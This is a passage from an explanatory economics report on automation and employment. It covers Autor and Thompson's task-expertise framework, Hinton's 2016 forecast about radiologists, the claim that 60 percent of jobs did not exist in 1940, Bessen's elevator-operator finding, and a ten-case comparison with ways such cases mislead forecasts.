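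The study tested this on 303 occupations by scoring how much expertise each task requires, based on the words in its official description. Words that are rare in ordinary reading and tend to appear in one specialized subject counted as signs of expertise. A language model then matched task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to show which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. Two thirds of the lost tasks were routine, compared with 17 percent of the new ones.

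The scoring is clever but crude. It rates dental assistants above computer scientists, and it gives executives low scores because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency". Even so, it predicts pay fairly well, including among occupations whose workers have similar education. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 2 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, compared with other occupations. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and workers.

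These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. For each occupation, they calculated how the expertise required would have changed if all its 1977 routine tasks had disappeared. Pay rose in occupations where the remaining work would have been harder and fell where it would have been easier.

The evidence on employment is weaker. In the full sample, the same test showed essentially no effect on the number of workers. A clear effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They dropped these because their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But occupations that nearly vanished are especially relevant to forecasters worried about AI. The test also leaves out typists and bank tellers, because the researchers classified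 all their tasks as routine, which left none to score.

In Autor and Thompson's data, average pay for women rose by about 9 percent a decade, or roughly 41 percent over the period. Most bookkeeping clerks are women, so the 39 percent rise in their average pay may owe more to the general rise in women's pay than to the computer. If the least skilled clerks left, average pay would also have risen without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson say their data are not precise enough to separate higher pay for the same workers from a change in who holds the job.

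Part of the 175 percent growth in inventory clerks may come from how the occupation is defined. Autor and Thompson count 1.48 million stock and inventory clerks in 2018, while the Bureau counts 828,000 shipping, receiving and inventory clerks in 2025. The larger group presumably includes people who stock shelves. If the 1980 census put some of those workers in another category, reclassification accounts for part of the increase.

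Another, simpler explanation for the decline in bookkeeping clerks is that software lets fewer of them keep the same books. The Bureau expects further losses for this reason. Autor and Thompson accept that this explanation is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output is elastic. Both explanations could be true, and the rise in pay alone can't show how much each contributed.

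Their framework is still clearly better than counting how many of a job's tasks a machine can do, because that count would have given bookkeeping and inventory clerks the same forecast. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) extends the argument to AI. The argument implies that people who welcome AI for taking over the difficult parts of their work should worry about their pay, while those who lose only the drudgery may earn more in an occupation that hires fewer beginners.

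The framework also assumes that the tasks a machine leaves behind stay within the same occupation, which was not true of typing. Someone applying it to paralegals would first ask whether AI takes over the easy or the hard parts of preparing a case, but would also have to ask whether a lawyer with the same software would still send the work to a paralegal.

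## Radiologists and the forecast of 2016

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would soon do this better than they could. The United States has more radiologists now than it did in 2016, and the forecast has become the standard example of an AI expert being wrong about jobs. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses it to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. Unlike the cases of tellers and typists, this one involves AI itself, so its relevance doesn't depend on how closely an older machine resembles AI.

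### What Hinton said

In November 2016, Hinton told a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that "people should stop training radiologists now", as quoted by the machine learning podcast Data Skeptic. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already", according to the transcript in MRIquestions' *Is the singularity near*.

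The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosing from images, which was within his expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, and Hinton was not an expert on those.

American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, and roughly 1,200 finish each year. If hospitals had followed the advice and stopped admitting trainees after the speech, the last trainees would have qualified around 2021, and the country would now have some 6,000 fewer radiologists, a reduction of about one in six.

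In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He now expects a radiologist and AI to interpret most images together. The article describes the original forecast as covering everything radiologists do, which goes further than his recorded words. But Hinton's own account somewhat understates the forecast, because telling hospitals to stop training radiologists implied a claim about the whole job.

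### Jobs, pay and training places

The table gives US figures from a study led by Ajay Malhotra of Yale, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

| | 2010 | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicing radiologists | 34,328 | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 | 11.5 (2022) | +4% |
| Residency (training) positions | 1,090 | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |
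| Radiologists in training | 4,584 | 5,630 (2024) | +23% |

The growth in headcount is modest. Total US employment rose by about 14 percent between 2010 and 2022, though it started from a slump. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* quotes an economist who estimates that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in the ten years since Hinton's speech. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, but its survey leaves out self-employed doctors and many partners in private practices.

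Radiologists' pay has risen too. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts the average at $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real gain was closer to a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a newer figure of $571,000, up 9 percent in a year.

Employers are struggling to hire radiologists. In May 2026 they had 7,469 open job postings, and 1,470 of those had been up for more than 60 days. Postings probably exaggerate the shortage, since employers in a field with high turnover always have some. HealthManagement (2025) estimates that the country has about 1,500 fewer radiologists than it needs, and a federal projection cited in Medicus Healthcare Solutions' *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage* puts the gap at 2,450 in 2027. These estimates equal between 4 and 7 percent of the workforce.

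Some of the evidence people cite is about a different occupation. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and don't need a medical degree. Hinton did not mention them. Jones also suggests that AI may be closing off entry to the occupation by taking over beginners' work. For radiologists, at least, the growth in training positions shows no sign of that yet.

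If AI reduced demand for radiologists, headcount would be one of the last figures to fall. The number of radiologists depends mostly on how many doctors hospitals trained years earlier, and while there is a shortage, employers can need fewer radiologists without dismissing any. Vacancies and pay should weaken first, and so far neither has.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Mousa's essay gives the fullest explanation of why AI has not replaced radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but most detect a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a CT scan of the lungs. About 60 percent cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans radiologists see. A radiologist who wanted help with a full day's work would have to switch between dozens of models and combine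 their results.

The models also do worse outside the hospitals where developers trained them. In 2017, a model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia, which seemed to support Hinton's forecast. But accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, which use different equipment and keep records differently. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

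Earlier software for reading scans had fallen short of expectations. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74 percent of American mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using such software caught barely half of the cancers, while another group looking at the same films without it caught 68 percent. Many of those using it seemed to look less carefully when it flagged nothing.

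That software was crude by today's standards, but the experiment is a reason to be careful about Hinton's revised forecast. A radiologist and an AI system are more accurate together only if the radiologist notices the system's mistakes. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz expects even a system that is better on average to make some errors that people would not.

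Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. That other work would only partly protect their jobs from AI. If AI did all the reading and the other work stayed in proportion to the number of scans, each scan would need 36 percent less of a radiologist's time, and hospitals would have to do 56 percent more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) to keep every radiologist busy. Even if AI cut reading time by only a fifth, it would save about 7 percent of all radiologists' hours, enough to close the current shortage. One of Mousa's readers also pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans.

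The law and insurance are further obstacles. The FDA lets companies sell an assistive tool, which a doctor must check, if it performs as well as tools already on the market. To sell a tool that works without a doctor, a company must also show that it will reject any scan it cannot read reliably. Malpractice policies often cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a physician makes the final reading.

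The insurance problem, at least, has a solution. The maker of IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor, promises to cover a clinic's losses from the software's mistakes if the clinic follows the FDA label. A company confident in its chest X-ray software could do the same.

The last reason is that faster reading may lead doctors to order more scans. Mousa's evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. That increase could plausibly have used up most of the time saved, though scanners were also getting faster then, and the productivity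 and scan figures come from different countries.

This is good evidence that demand for scans can grow a great deal, but not that AI caused the growth. By one 2024 estimate, only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had started using or testing it in radiology reported a high degree of success. Besides the aging population, Quiroz-Gutierrez cites wider health insurance as a reason for the rising demand. The Council of Economic Advisers listed radiologists as a Jevons example, but AI can't have made reading scans much cheaper if so few radiologists had much success with it.

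### Results from 2025 and 2026

The narrowness of the tools is becoming a weaker explanation. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software that finds lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other problems in the same image. It is one of the first FDA-cleared products of its kind built on a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts whole reports from a patient's images, earlier scans and clinical details. In November the FDA gave the developer's report-drafting software "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review but is not an approval (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

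General-purpose models have improved quickly as well. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested chatbots on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Within about three months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored as high as 57 percent, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

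The same laboratory's second exam, in 2026, had 200 cases and penalized confident mistakes but not answers of "I don't know." The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly level with the radiologists. So Hinton's prediction about image analysis was close to right on this exam, near the end of the ten years he had allowed.

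Models have done worse on other tests. *ABRA* (2026) tested general models in the kind of software that radiologists use. Most did very well when the test supplied the correct findings, but they scored between 0 and 0.25 out of 1 when they had to find and mark abnormalities themselves. That task is closer to a radiologist's work than naming the disease in an image that someone has already picked out. *ClinEdge* (2026) used 32 hard cases from real patients. Every model failed on the same third of them, so a hospital that checked one company's model against another's would have missed those errors.

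*ClinEdge* warns that its failure rates are not everyday error rates. Most scans are not hard cases, so AI could fail at the hard ones and still take over much of the work. In European breast screening, about 97 percent of mammograms are normal, according to the Berlin company Vara. In September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) calls it the first such clearance in breast screening. At least one radiologist must still read each remaining mammogram, and the certificate does not cover patients with symptoms.

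The certificate could save a lot of work. European programs usually have two doctors read every mammogram, so 1,000 women require 2,000 readings. If the software cleared half of the women, one or two doctors would read each of the other 500 mammograms, which would cut the readings by 50 to 75 percent. The half is an assumption, though, and Constantin notes that Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the software. Good evidence on how safely the software works alone will have to come from the screening programs.

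Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues against him. His hospitals would save money by replacing radiologists, so his opinion is weak evidence that AI is good enough to do their work. It does suggest that some hospitals would cut radiologist jobs if the rules let them.

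### Safe, early or protected

People draw three lessons from this case. One is that the job is safe, because radiologists do more than read scans and demand for scans keeps growing. Another is that Hinton got only the date wrong. The third is that licensing, payment rules and liability protect radiologists from software that could otherwise replace them. Radiologists would still be employed today under any of the three, so we can't use the headcount to choose between them.

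Gans leans toward the first. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival means that the air is fine. But most hospitals have not handed over the reading of scans to AI, so nobody has yet seen how radiologists fare when a hospital does. The job would look safe if hospitals let AI read most scans alone and still hired as many radiologists as before.

The evidence that Hinton got the date wrong is better, at least for the years up to 2024. A hospital needs radiologists, whatever the law says, when an AI tool checks for only one finding and loses 20 points of accuracy in a new hospital. Researchers could test whether this is still true by running AI on every scan at a group of hospitals whose images its developers had never used. If the AI matched the radiologists there, and hospitals legally free to use it soon hired fewer radiologists, Hinton would have been wrong mainly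 about the date.

Licensing will matter more as the models improve. In one online discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton*, a commenter took the forecast to mean that by November 2026 AI could replace radiologists except where regulations require a doctor. If the law protects radiologists' jobs, hiring should hold up even after AI matches their performance, and fall only where governments change the rules. With Vara's certificate, researchers could compare radiologists' hours and vacancies over time in screening programs that let the software read mammograms without a doctor and in similar programs that keep two doctors on every mammogram. They would also have to count other departments, because radiologists who leave screening may move to other scans.

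The law requires a physician to read each scan, but it doesn't set how many physicians a hospital needs. If good draft reports let each radiologist sign off twice as many scans, hospitals could halve the radiologist hours they need without breaking any rule. So the number of reports a radiologist signs each day is worth watching even if the rules never change. If that number doubles and vacancies stay hard to fill, the argument that growing demand preserves jobs will have passed its first real test with AI.

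AI did not replace radiologists in the decade after the forecast, and for now the best explanation is that the forecast set too early a date. The rules probably explain a growing part of why they still have their jobs. The claim that the job is safe is still untested, and bank tellers also looked safe for about four decades. Hospitals may be slow to reorganize around AI, as AT&T was with dial telephones, but that would help radiologists already in practice more than new ones. A medical student who chooses radiology in 2027 would qualify around 2032 and might hope to work until the 2060s.

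## Two claims about the whole economy: new jobs since 1940 and the vanished elevator operator

Each case so far concerns one occupation or industry, and a forecaster can usually answer a reassuring case with an alarming one. Two statistics seem to settle the matter because they cover the whole US economy. Both come from careful research, but people who quote them usually claim more than it found. The first is that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. The second is that automation has eliminated only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator.

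### Bank of America's use of history

Bank of America's economists used the 60 percent figure in a report of April 28, 2026, to argue against fears of mass job loss from AI (described in Lichtenberg 2026, *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*). They gave data scientists and social media managers as examples of jobs that barely existed 20 years ago, and pointed to the long decline in farm employment.

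The bank also cited the cash machine, the word processor, the spreadsheet and online shopping, and gave the most favorable account of each. It said word processors moved clerical workers toward coordination and communication, but most typing jobs disappeared. It said online shopping did not eliminate retail jobs, since the country still has 15 to 16 million retail workers, about as many as in the 1990s. Total US employment has grown by more than a fifth since then, so retail's share has fallen.

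The economists described agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, as "AI as worker itself" and as more disruptive than AI that assists with single tasks. None of the machines in their examples could work that way, so the examples are of little help in judging the risk that most worried the bank.

### Where the 60 percent comes from

The figure comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of new work, meaning job titles or tasks that did not exist at an earlier date. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Clerks use an index of about 35,000 occupational titles to assign each answer to one of several hundred broader occupations. When clerks keep finding an answer that fits no title, Census Bureau managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor"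 in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000.

Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and picked out the additions, excluding rewordings of existing entries. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

The index lists job titles but not how many people hold them, so the study estimated those numbers by assuming that workers are spread evenly over the titles within each occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. In an occupation with a million workers, that is 50,000 people, even if only 5,000 actually hold the new titles. Added up across all occupations, these estimates put roughly 60 percent of 2018 employment in titles added since 1940.

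The method could be wrong in either direction. New titles are often narrow specialties with fewer workers than an old general title, which would make the 60 percent estimate too high. But the Census Bureau seldom removes obsolete titles from the index, which makes the share of new titles look smaller than it is. Autor and colleagues call their estimates approximate. When they checked the method against individual answers from 1940, occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional.

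In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the same four economists replaced the assumption with a direct count by matching people's own job descriptions to the index. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the same title reports that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. For the older figure of 60 percent to be right as well, some 42 percent of workers would have to hold titles introduced between 1940 and 1970. That is a large share, even though the postwar decades added many clerical and factory titles. The direct count may be too low, because someone who writes only "engineer" will match an old title even if her specialty is new. The true share is uncertain, but 60 percent is probably too high.

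### New titles and new kinds of work

A job title's date is the year the Census Bureau recognized it, but the work may be much older. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, forty years before "airplane designer" entered the index. "Sommelier" entered in 2010, but restaurants had long employed people to serve wine. Autor and colleagues write that new work often reflects new expertise within an existing activity, or growth in a niche such as nail care, "rather than a fundamentally new human endeavor".

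People often drop this qualification when they quote the study. The investment firm Apollo substituted occupations for job titles in its chart *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist in* (2024). Autor also spoke loosely in MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows*, saying that about six in ten current jobs didn't exist in 1940, though the article later explains that a title's listing date is not when the work began.

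ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), from a technology think tank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined US occupations from 1850 to 2015 and found that growth in existing occupations, not new ones, more than made up for jobs lost to technology. The difference between titles and occupations probably explains the disagreement. Nursing, for example, has grown enormously since 1940. All those jobs belong to an old occupation in a count of broad occupations, but many are in specialties that a count of titles would treat as new.

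The 60 percent figure also doesn't measure how many old jobs disappeared. About 47 million Americans had jobs in 1940, and 156 million did in 2018. If 60 percent of the 2018 total held new titles, the other 40 percent comes to 62 million people, so employment in the old titles grew by about a third overall, even though some of those titles lost most of their workers. Bank of America used the figure to argue that an economy can replace most of its jobs after machines take them, but it is weak evidence for that because the US economy did not have to do so between 1940 and 2018.

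Even if the claim is taken at face value, the change was slow. A shift of about 11 percent of employment into new job titles each decade would have produced it in 78 years.

### What creates new work, and what automation does

Many new titles have little to do with technology. "Tattooer" (1950), "conference planner" (1990) and "drama therapist" (2018) reflect changing tastes and incomes. Autor and colleagues found that new titles appeared faster in occupations where aging and other demographic changes increased demand, and more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports.

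To study technology, they compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing apparatus matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for repairing fingernails, which matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

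Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles. Automation patents made no clear difference once the study took augmentation into account. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that automation creates jobs, because the new work came from other inventions and from rising demand. The two kinds of patent are hard to separate in practice, though, because occupations with many of one kind usually had many of the other, and a single patent could help one occupation while automating another. A patent for storing confidential information, for example, counted as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for billing clerks.

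Autor and colleagues then examined what happened to employment. Because companies may develop inventions for occupations that are already growing, the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict which occupations later inventions would affect. For each kind of patent, the table gives the estimated change in an occupation's employment over a decade when the occupation has 10 percent more of those patents.

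| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation patents | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation patents | −0.28% (uncertain) | −0.51% |

The effects look small because 10 percent is a small difference. Some occupations had many times as many patents as others.

Automation removed more jobs from an occupation in the second period than in the first, and augmentation added fewer. In a plain-language summary, Autor and colleagues say this "tentatively suggests automation may be pulling ahead". The caution is needed because the margins of error for the earlier period are wide and this way of measuring inventions is new. But simpler estimates from the same data show the same shift, which began decades before current AI. The results compare occupations with each other, so they can't show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

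A steady flow of new job titles did not mean an occupation would stay safe. Typists, secretaries and stenographers were among the occupations that added jobs and titles quickly between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 they added few titles and declined.

### Who got the new work

Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across the economy much as existing work was, and a good deal of it was in middle-wage factory and office jobs that did not require a degree. Since 1980, new work has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

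College-educated workers benefited from this change because new professional jobs fully replaced the new middle-paid jobs they no longer got. For workers without a college education, most of the replacement jobs were in low-paid personal and health services. A high share of new work in an occupation doesn't mean it pays well. By 2018, according to MIT News, titles added since 1940 accounted for about 85 percent of jobs in health services, such as health aide, and 46 percent in manufacturing.

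New work tends to pay more than other work in the same occupation. In 1940, people in newly listed titles earned about 6 percent more than similar workers in the same occupation. The direct count of recent workers also shows a premium, which the MIT Stone Center describes as four times larger for titles linked to technology than for others. The premium shrinks as more people learn the skills. Some of it may reflect more capable workers choosing new fields, which the census can't measure.

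Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new titles and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, so new work seldom helps older workers who lose their jobs to automation. Older telephone operators had the same difficulty after the switch to dialing. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) followed individual workers through US administrative records and found that labor-saving technology reduced the earnings of those exposed to it.

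Governments can influence where new work appears. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in certain counties as part of a program to produce weapons. By 1950, the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones, although there had been no difference in 1940. The effect is small, but the program wasn't designed to create new kinds of work.

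The study supports the claim that for almost eighty years the US economy kept producing specialties that needed people. A count of past job titles can't show whether people will also get the new work created by much more capable AI.

### One occupation out of 271

The elevator operator statistic comes from a single paragraph in Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Bessen examined what had become of the 1950 census's 271 detailed occupations by 2010. Many had disappeared, but he could attribute only the elevator operator's disappearance largely to automation. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US* spread the finding and predicted that the pattern would continue. Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* later cited it as a reason for optimism about AI.

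The shift to automatic elevators was also gradual. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, they were available from 1900, but Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable riding in them.

Bessen sorted the other vanished occupations by cause. According to Fox News, citing Quartz, 32, such as boardinghouse keeper, disappeared because demand fell, and five, such as telegraph operator, became technologically obsolete. With the elevator operator, the total is 38, or about one in seven of the 1950 occupations. The Census Bureau merges very small occupations into larger ones, so Bessen had to judge what had happened to each occupation that the bureau had renamed or merged.

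Bessen's categories suit his purpose of finding out whether employment falls when machines take over tasks. They are less suited to counting the workers whom technology harmed. He did not count telegraph operators as automated, because their service lost its customers to newer technology, but technology still put operators out of work. A count of all the occupations that technology ended would include at least six.

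Bessen also excludes self-service from his definition. He says that an airline ticket kiosk is not automation, because it moves the work from the ticket agent to the traveler. By that rule, a typist who lost her job because her manager started typing his own letters did not lose it to automation. Autor and colleagues' method counts a patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automation of laundry work, while Bessen would presumably say that demand for laundry had fallen.

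### An occupation that loses nine workers in ten

An occupation counts as eliminated only if it disappears completely. Suppose an occupation had 100,000 workers in 1950 and machines reduced that to 10,000 by 2010. It would not count as eliminated, even though 90 percent of its jobs were gone. Total US employment grew about 2.4-fold over those sixty years, so the occupation would have needed roughly 236,000 workers in 2010 to keep its share of all jobs, and it would have had about 4 percent of that number.

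A hypothetical economy has ten such occupations and a million workers in all. If one occupation vanishes and the rest are unaffected, 900,000 jobs remain. If the other nine also shrink by 90 percent each, only 90,000 remain. A count like Bessen's would be the same in both cases, because automation has eliminated one occupation out of ten.

Farming, for example, is still an occupation, although its share of US employment fell by more than 95 percent, by Bank of America's figures. Telephone operators also still counted as an occupation despite the dial telephone. Bessen himself notes that their numbers fell, and he says that partial automation can reduce employment.

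Tracking each group's share of employment reveals changes that a list of vanished occupations would almost entirely miss. Wyatt and Hecker (2006), in *Occupational Changes*, tracked these shares across the twentieth century. Professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers, excluding household servants, grew from a quarter of US employment in 1910 to three quarters in 2000. Everyone else, including farmers and most laborers, shrank to the remaining quarter.

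Bessen's count is still useful against forecasts that whole occupations will be automated. The 2013 Oxford estimate of jobs at high risk started from 70 occupations that researchers had assessed by hand. They judged 37 of these, including accountants and loan officers, fully automatable with the technology of the time. Bessen points out that none had been fully automated by 2016. Three years is a short test, but his sixty-year count also suggests that machines rarely took over every task in an occupation.

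The main result of his paper gets much less attention. From 1980 to 2013, employment grew faster in occupations whose workers used computers more, and more slowly in occupations where other workers in the same industry used them more. The two effects nearly canceled out, leaving a gain of about 0.45 percent a year, while work moved from low-paid occupations to better-paid ones that required new skills. These are correlations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing. In his measure, Bessen also assumes that a worker starts and controls each automated system and passes its results on to others. That described office software reasonably well in 2013, but it does not fit agentic AI well.

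## How the choice and telling of cases biases forecasts

Bank of America's economists could cite cash machines, word processors and spreadsheets in one report because each story can be told with a good ending. Most can also be told with a bad one, often by following the same figures to a later date. The table compares the ten main cases. Some of its percentages are approximate because they combine counts from different sources.

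| Case | Popular claim | Headcount, short window | Headcount, long window | Pay | Incumbents | Main rival cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers, US | The cash machine created teller jobs | +10% (1980–2010) | −32% (1980–2025) | No long series | Unknown | Looser branching laws | Weak on cause |
| Hand spinners, Britain | Usually left out | No count | 700,000 to almost none (1770–1830s) | Already low before the machines | Unknown | Less farm work for women | Strong on lost jobs, moderate on lasting unemployment |
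| Handloom weavers, Britain | The power loom ruined them | +30% (1806–1820) | −95% (1806–1860) | −59% (1806–1820) | Many stayed and grew poor | Easy entry to the trade | Strong on pay, weak on the loom as cause before 1820 |
| Mill weavers, US | Machines added jobs for decades | Rose (19th century) | Fell (20th century) | No figure | Unknown | Population growth, later imports | Moderate |
| Farm workers, US | They moved to better jobs | Farm population up (1920–1933) | −46% (1910–1960) | Lower for those pushed out (uncertain) | Hired hands left, farmers gained | Better jobs in cities | Moderate, mostly on men |
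| Telephone operators, US | The dial abolished the job | +38% (1920–1940) | Local operators gone by 1978 | Lower-paid work for many | Older women often stopped working | The Great Depression | Strongest of the ten |
| Bootmakers, England | The work changed but the number of workers didn't | No figure | −3% (1851–1911) | No record | Mostly kept their trade | Population roughly doubled | Good on who stayed, none on pay |
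| Typists, US | The computer wiped them out | Near the peak in 1983 | −95% (1983–2025) | No series | Unknown | New job titles | Strong on the decline, rough on its size |
| Bookkeeping clerks, US | Accountants gained more jobs than clerks lost | Steady (1983–1987) | −32% (1980–2018) | +39% (1980–2018) | Unknown | Accounting and payroll software | Weak on the spreadsheet's role |
| Radiologists, US | The AI expert was wrong about jobs | About +10% (2016–2026) | Too early | Up about a tenth in real terms (2015–2025) | Still in practice | Aging population | Strong on headcount, none on hospitals that let AI read alone |

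In four of the ten cases (tellers, both groups of weavers, and operators), headcount rose while the machine spread and fell later. The rise lasted 14 years or more for the handloom weavers, three decades for the tellers, and most of a century for the American mill weavers, so the cases don't suggest a standard delay before headcount falls. All ten cases also have a rival explanation large enough to matter.

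The cases differ most in what happened to pay and to the people already in the job. The number of handloom weavers grew as their pay collapsed, while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell as their average pay rose. In the only three cases where researchers have traced individual workers, older operators and hired farmhands fared badly, but established bootmakers mostly kept their trade.

### Six ways to get a case wrong

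The bank teller case is reassuring if the account ends early, because teller jobs declined after 2010. Accounts that end early are usually reassuring, since demand may still be growing and companies take years to reorganize. They can also be alarming, because job losses show up before job creation, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues. The British cotton industry fits this pattern for a while, since it shrank between 1831 and 1847 before growing again.

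Counting jobs instead of people hides the harm to telephone operators. There were more of them nationally in 1940 than in 1920, even though dial telephones had ended many operators' careers. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) offers a reason why workers can be harmed while headcount barely changes. Automation tends to hit occupations that need similar skills, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily take are under pressure too. Many people therefore stay in their occupation and earn less. The paper estimates that about 40 percent of a relative fall in demand for an occupation passes through to wages, and that moving to other work recovers only 20 percent of the lost pay.

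People tend to find a steady headcount too reassuring, but they can also find a falling one too alarming if employers are mostly just not replacing workers who leave, as may have happened with bookkeeping clerks.

Attributing a change with several causes to one machine can bias a forecast in either direction. Blaming the power loom for the whole fall in handloom weavers' pay by 1820 makes machines look more destructive than they were. The spreadsheet story makes the same mistake but is too reassuring, because the number of accountants was already rising before spreadsheets went on sale.

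People also tend to choose cases that will surprise their audience. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, uses tellers and radiologists to argue that people should expect neither utopia nor ruin from AI, and calls the teller story "The ATM Paradox". Most people expect cash machines to eliminate teller jobs, so the story is more interesting if they didn't. This favors reassuring cases for a general audience. Economists mostly expect labor markets to adjust, so lasting harm is more surprising to them, and research papers may favor cases that show it.

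Some cases go uncited because few records of them survive, and this nearly happened to the hand spinners. The economic historian Jonathan Jayes lists servants, musicians and shepherds among those whose displacement historians have described but hardly measured. Player pianos replaced some of the musicians, and wire fences replaced shepherds in Australia and South Africa. Poor and scattered workers are the least likely to appear in statistics, so these gaps probably make past displacement look less harmful than it was. But people who moved quietly into better work also left few records, which would have the opposite effect.

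The last mistake is to assume that an unchanged job title means an unchanged job. The number of English bootmakers held steady, for example, even though their work shifted from craft to factory production. The opposite mistake is to treat a new title as a new job, when some typists became administrative assistants without changing what they did.

Counts of job titles also miss tasks that spread to everyone. The economist Lawrence Summers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that few people once used keyboards and now everybody does, but fewer people have a job that consists only of typing. Someone counting typists would wrongly conclude that typing had nearly died out.

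### What the debate over automation leaves out

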